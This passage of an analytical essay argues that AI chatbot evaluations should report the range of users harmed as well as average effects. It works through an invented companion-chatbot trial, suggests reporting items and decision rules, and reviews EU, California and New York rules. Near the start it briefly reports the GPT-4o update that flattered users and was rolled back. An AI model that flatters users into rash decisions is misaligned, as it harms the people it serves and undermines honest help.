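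OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all.

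Calculating a range from these A/B tests would probably not have prevented the launch. Suppose 70% of users approved of the old version and 72% approved of the new one. Then between 0% and 28% of users approved of the old version but not the new one. But the ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest that a user whom the chatbot flattered into a rash decision might well approve of the new version. That user would fall outside this group, so OpenAI needed to measure an outcome other than approval.

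Detecting rare, severe outcomes would also have required a larger test. A trial needs about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in psychiatric admissions from 0.2% to 0.3%. Those 80,000 people would have been 0.016% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Following them for long enough, and learning about admissions from a source other than the chat, would have been harder.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, publish the known limitations of each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under these rules, a good average no longer guarantees a launch. But OpenAI did not commit to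 estimating how many users an update leaves worse off. Early testing by volunteers cannot provide that estimate, because the volunteers may differ from other users and have no randomly chosen comparison group.

### One trial, written up three ways

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80,000 adults to use a companion chatbot for three months or to go without one. At the end, 60% of people without the chatbot feel better than they did at the start, compared with 62% of those with it. Psychiatric admissions occur in 0.2% of people without the chatbot and 0.3% of those with it. A fifth of the participants were lonely before the trial.

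| | Share of participants | Feel better without | Feel better with | Admitted without | Admitted with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already lonely | 20% | 50% | 40% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Not lonely | 80% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 62% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Someone who decides by averages might write:

> The chatbot raised the share of people who felt better by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.7). It raised the admission rate by 0.1 points (0.03 to 0.17). People who were already lonely did worse with the chatbot on both outcomes. We recommend offering it only to people who are not lonely.

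This is a good recommendation. It would raise the share of people who feel better to 64%, which is more than if everybody or nobody had the chatbot, and it would leave the admission rate at 0.2%. Without the subgroup results, the developer would have had to decide whether 20 more people feeling better is worth one more admission.

Someone who reports the range would add:

> Between 0% and 38% of people would have felt better without the chatbot but not with it. Taking loneliness into account narrows this range to 2–36%. The chatbot caused between 0.1% and 0.3% of people to be admitted.

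The 2% comes from lonely people, whose rate of feeling better fell by ten points. Splitting people by loneliness does not narrow the range for admissions, because neither group's admission rate fell. The recommended policy gives the chatbot only to people who are not lonely, but it could still stop up to 32.5% of them from feeling better, or 26% of everyone.

With an added assumption, the analyst could write:

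> If people who would feel better even without the chatbot are at least as likely as others to feel better with it, the share harmed on this outcome is at most 23%.

The 23% limit is 60% multiplied by 38%, which is the share harmed if the two outcomes are independent. If the assumption holds separately among lonely people and among everyone else, the limit is 22%. If experts put the correlation between the two outcomes at 0.2 to 0.4, the estimated share harmed is between 13% and 18%.

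For admissions, the same assumption only lowers the upper end from 0.3% to 0.299%, because so few people would be admitted without the chatbot. To get a single figure, the analyst would have to assume that the chatbot prevents no admissions, which would mean it causes the admission of exactly 0.1% of people. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot that refers people in crisis to a helpline.

### What to publish

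The three write-ups use the same data and don't contradict one another, so one document can include all three. With the items below, a reader who holds any of the three views can check the calculations and reach a decision.

| Item | In the invented trial |
|---|---|
| The comparison | No companion chatbot for three months |
| Results for each group | The rates above, or the full distribution if the outcome is a score |
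| Range without covariates | 0 to 38% for feeling better, 0.1% to 0.3% for admission |
| Range with covariates | 2% to 36% for feeling better, 0.1% to 0.3% for admission |
| Range with covariates, including sampling error | 1.7% to 36.5% for feeling better, 0.03% to 0.35% for admission |
| Each added assumption, by name | Non-negative correlation, for the limits of 23% and 22% |
| Severity | Separate ranges for mood and for admission |
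| Who was not studied | People under 18, and anyone who left before the end |

An evaluation should first report what the system was compared with, because the other figures can't be interpreted without it. A test of a model update, for instance, normally measures harm only relative to the previous version.

When outcomes are measured as scores, developers should publish each group's distribution as well as its average, since averages alone were not enough to calculate exact ranges in the loneliness trials. A file listing how many people in each group got each score would let anyone calculate these ranges and choose their own cutoff for a serious loss.

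Publishing the range both with and without covariates shows how much the extra information narrows it. In a small study, the extra information can make the range wider. Qi and Xiong compared intervals that used patients' intermediate health states with simpler ones based only on final outcomes, giving both methods the same total number of observations. The simpler intervals were narrower in all six settings with the smallest simulated samples, but with the largest samples, the intervals that used intermediate states were narrower in five of the six.

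Qi and Xiong also propose a reporting procedure for simulated patients, and parts of it would suit trials with real users. The analyst states what information the calculation used, shows how the range changes as each assumption is weakened, and reports null results. The analyst also labels each range as sharp or outer. An outer range is correct but may be wider than necessary, so a better calculation might narrow it without new data.

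An evaluation should report the share harmed separately for outcomes of different severity, because a single figure would count a person who misses out on feeling better the same as a person who is admitted to hospital. Separate figures also preserve the narrow range for admissions, which a combined measure of "any harm" would lose.

Dropout can matter more than any other item. Suppose 5% of the chatbot group leave the trial early and the developer never learns what happened to them. If all of them had been admitted to hospital, the admission rate with the chatbot would be about 5.3%, so without further assumptions the upper end of the range rises from 0.3% to 5.3%. The true figure is very unlikely to be that high, but the developer can rule it out only by making an assumption about the people who left or by finding their hospital records. The report should state which the developer did.

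### Using each end in a decision

A developer could turn Kallus's idea of flagging harmful changes into a rule by deciding, before the trial, the largest share of users it would accept as harmed on each outcome. After allowing for sampling error, if the lower end of the range is above that share, the system harms too many users. If the upper end is below it, the trial has ruled out a harmed share that large. Otherwise, the trial doesn't show whether the system harms too many users.

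With sampling error, the invented trial puts the share of people whose admission the chatbot caused between 0.03% and 0.35%. The conclusion depends on the limit the developer chose:

| Largest acceptable share | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | The chatbot exceeds the limit |
| 0.05% | Unresolved, but a trial about twice as large could show that the chatbot exceeds the limit |
| 0.2% | Unresolved, and a larger trial would not help |
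| 0.5% | The chatbot is within the limit |

The second and third rows require different responses. A limit of 0.05% lies outside the range of 0.1% to 0.3%, so only sampling error makes the result unclear. A limit of 0.2% lies inside that range, so the developer would need better covariates or an assumption it is willing to defend.

A developer can also choose the largest share of harmed users it would accept, then calculate how strong an assumption it needs to conclude that the true share is no larger. Suppose it would accept a chatbot that stops at most 10% of people from feeling better. Neither the range of 2% to 36% nor an upper limit of 23% shows whether the chatbot meets that standard. Given the overall rates, the share harmed is 10% or less only if the correlation between people's outcomes with and without the chatbot is at least 0.54. Experts can then discuss whether people who would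 feel better without the chatbot are that much more likely to feel better with it.

The two ends of the range also suggest different work on the product. If the lower end is above zero, a developer can focus on the groups that do worse on average, here lonely people. For a rare outcome, the upper end is the rate among people who have the system. A developer can therefore lower it by preventing admissions whatever their cause, for example by getting users in crisis to a doctor sooner, without knowing which admissions the chatbot would have caused.

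### Objections

Many of these ranges will be wide, reflecting the limits of what the trial can show. A range such as "0 to 38%" may frighten readers or lead them to conclude that the trial was uninformative, but leaving it out invites them to read a small average gain as proof that hardly anybody was harmed. Wide ranges are a bigger problem for scores, where a small average difference usually gives a range close to 0 to 100%, which isn't worth printing for every questionnaire. A developer could instead publish the score distributions and give a range only for large losses. Starting scores can narrow that range considerably.

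A related worry is that people will take the upper end as an estimate, and that the invented trial would produce the headline "Chatbot harms 38% of users". Qi and Xiong state that an upper end is "not evidence that this much harm actually occurs", but a warning of this kind is easy to cut from a news story. It may help to describe the two extremes as numbers of people:

| Out of 1,000 people | Helped | Harmed | Feel better either way | Feel better in neither case |
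|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 20 | 0 | 600 | 380 |
| Most harmed | 400 | 380 | 220 | 0 |

Anyone who quotes the 380 harmed will then see the 400 helped beside it. Some readers would probably still misunderstand. Developers who worry about this could report the lower end first, since that is the part the trial proves.

Developers can also choose outcomes that make their systems look good. If the developer in the example counted only admissions that lasted more than a month, and these occurred in 0.03% of chatbot users, the upper end would fall to a tenth of what it was, even though the chatbot had not changed. Coarser scales and weaker comparisons also lower the upper end. The choice of outcome can make averages misleading too, as OpenAI found when it relied on whether users liked an update. Publicly registering the outcomes and the comparison before the trial would prevent a developer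 from picking them afterwards. The developer could still register easy outcomes, so someone outside the company should help choose at least one severe outcome.

Collecting covariates reduces users' privacy, and the ones that narrow the range most may be the most sensitive, such as a history of mental illness. Developers can limit this loss because they need covariates only from people who agree to join a trial, and can publish group totals instead of individual records. In the invented trial, one yes/no question about loneliness was enough to prove harm and to find a better policy. If a group is small enough to identify someone, developers can merge it with another, which makes the range wider but still correct. However, better privacy may mean less verification, because outsiders cannot check a range calculated from private records unless the developer gives them access.

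Supporters of averages are right that this extra reporting would not change a correct decision for anyone who weighs harm and benefit equally. But the range shows people who weigh them differently when their weighting affects the decision. One example is the decision to offer the invented chatbot to everyone, judged only by whether people feel better. The average gain is 2 points, and the share harmed is between 2% and 36%.

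- Someone who counts one case of harm as more than two cases of benefit should reject the offer whatever the true share is.
- Someone who counts it as less than about 1.05 cases of benefit should accept it whatever the true share is.
- For anyone in between, the decision depends on a share that the trial cannot determine.

Supporters of averages would reply that they had already found a better policy, which is to leave out lonely people. That policy has an average gain of 4 points and harms between 0 and 26% of people. Anyone who considers one case of harm equivalent to less than about 1.15 cases of benefit should accept it. For everyone else, the decision depends on the true share harmed. Supporters of averages lose nothing if the range is published, and regulators or users with other priorities can see whether they have reason to disagree.

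### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Current law does not require developers to compare their users with people who don't have the system, or to estimate how many users are worse off. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which both concentrate on severe, large-scale risks. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, but not the comparison or the estimate.

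The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to one person's health. These reports, like counts from usage logs, have no comparison group, so regulators could not use them to tell how many emergencies the system had caused.

The EU's ban on manipulative techniques comes closer to the question, because whether it applies depends on what people would otherwise have decided. A regulator enforcing it might want a trial with a comparison group, and could use the lower end of the range to show that a technique had changed some people's decisions for the worse. But the ban does not require developers to run such a trial or publish the results.
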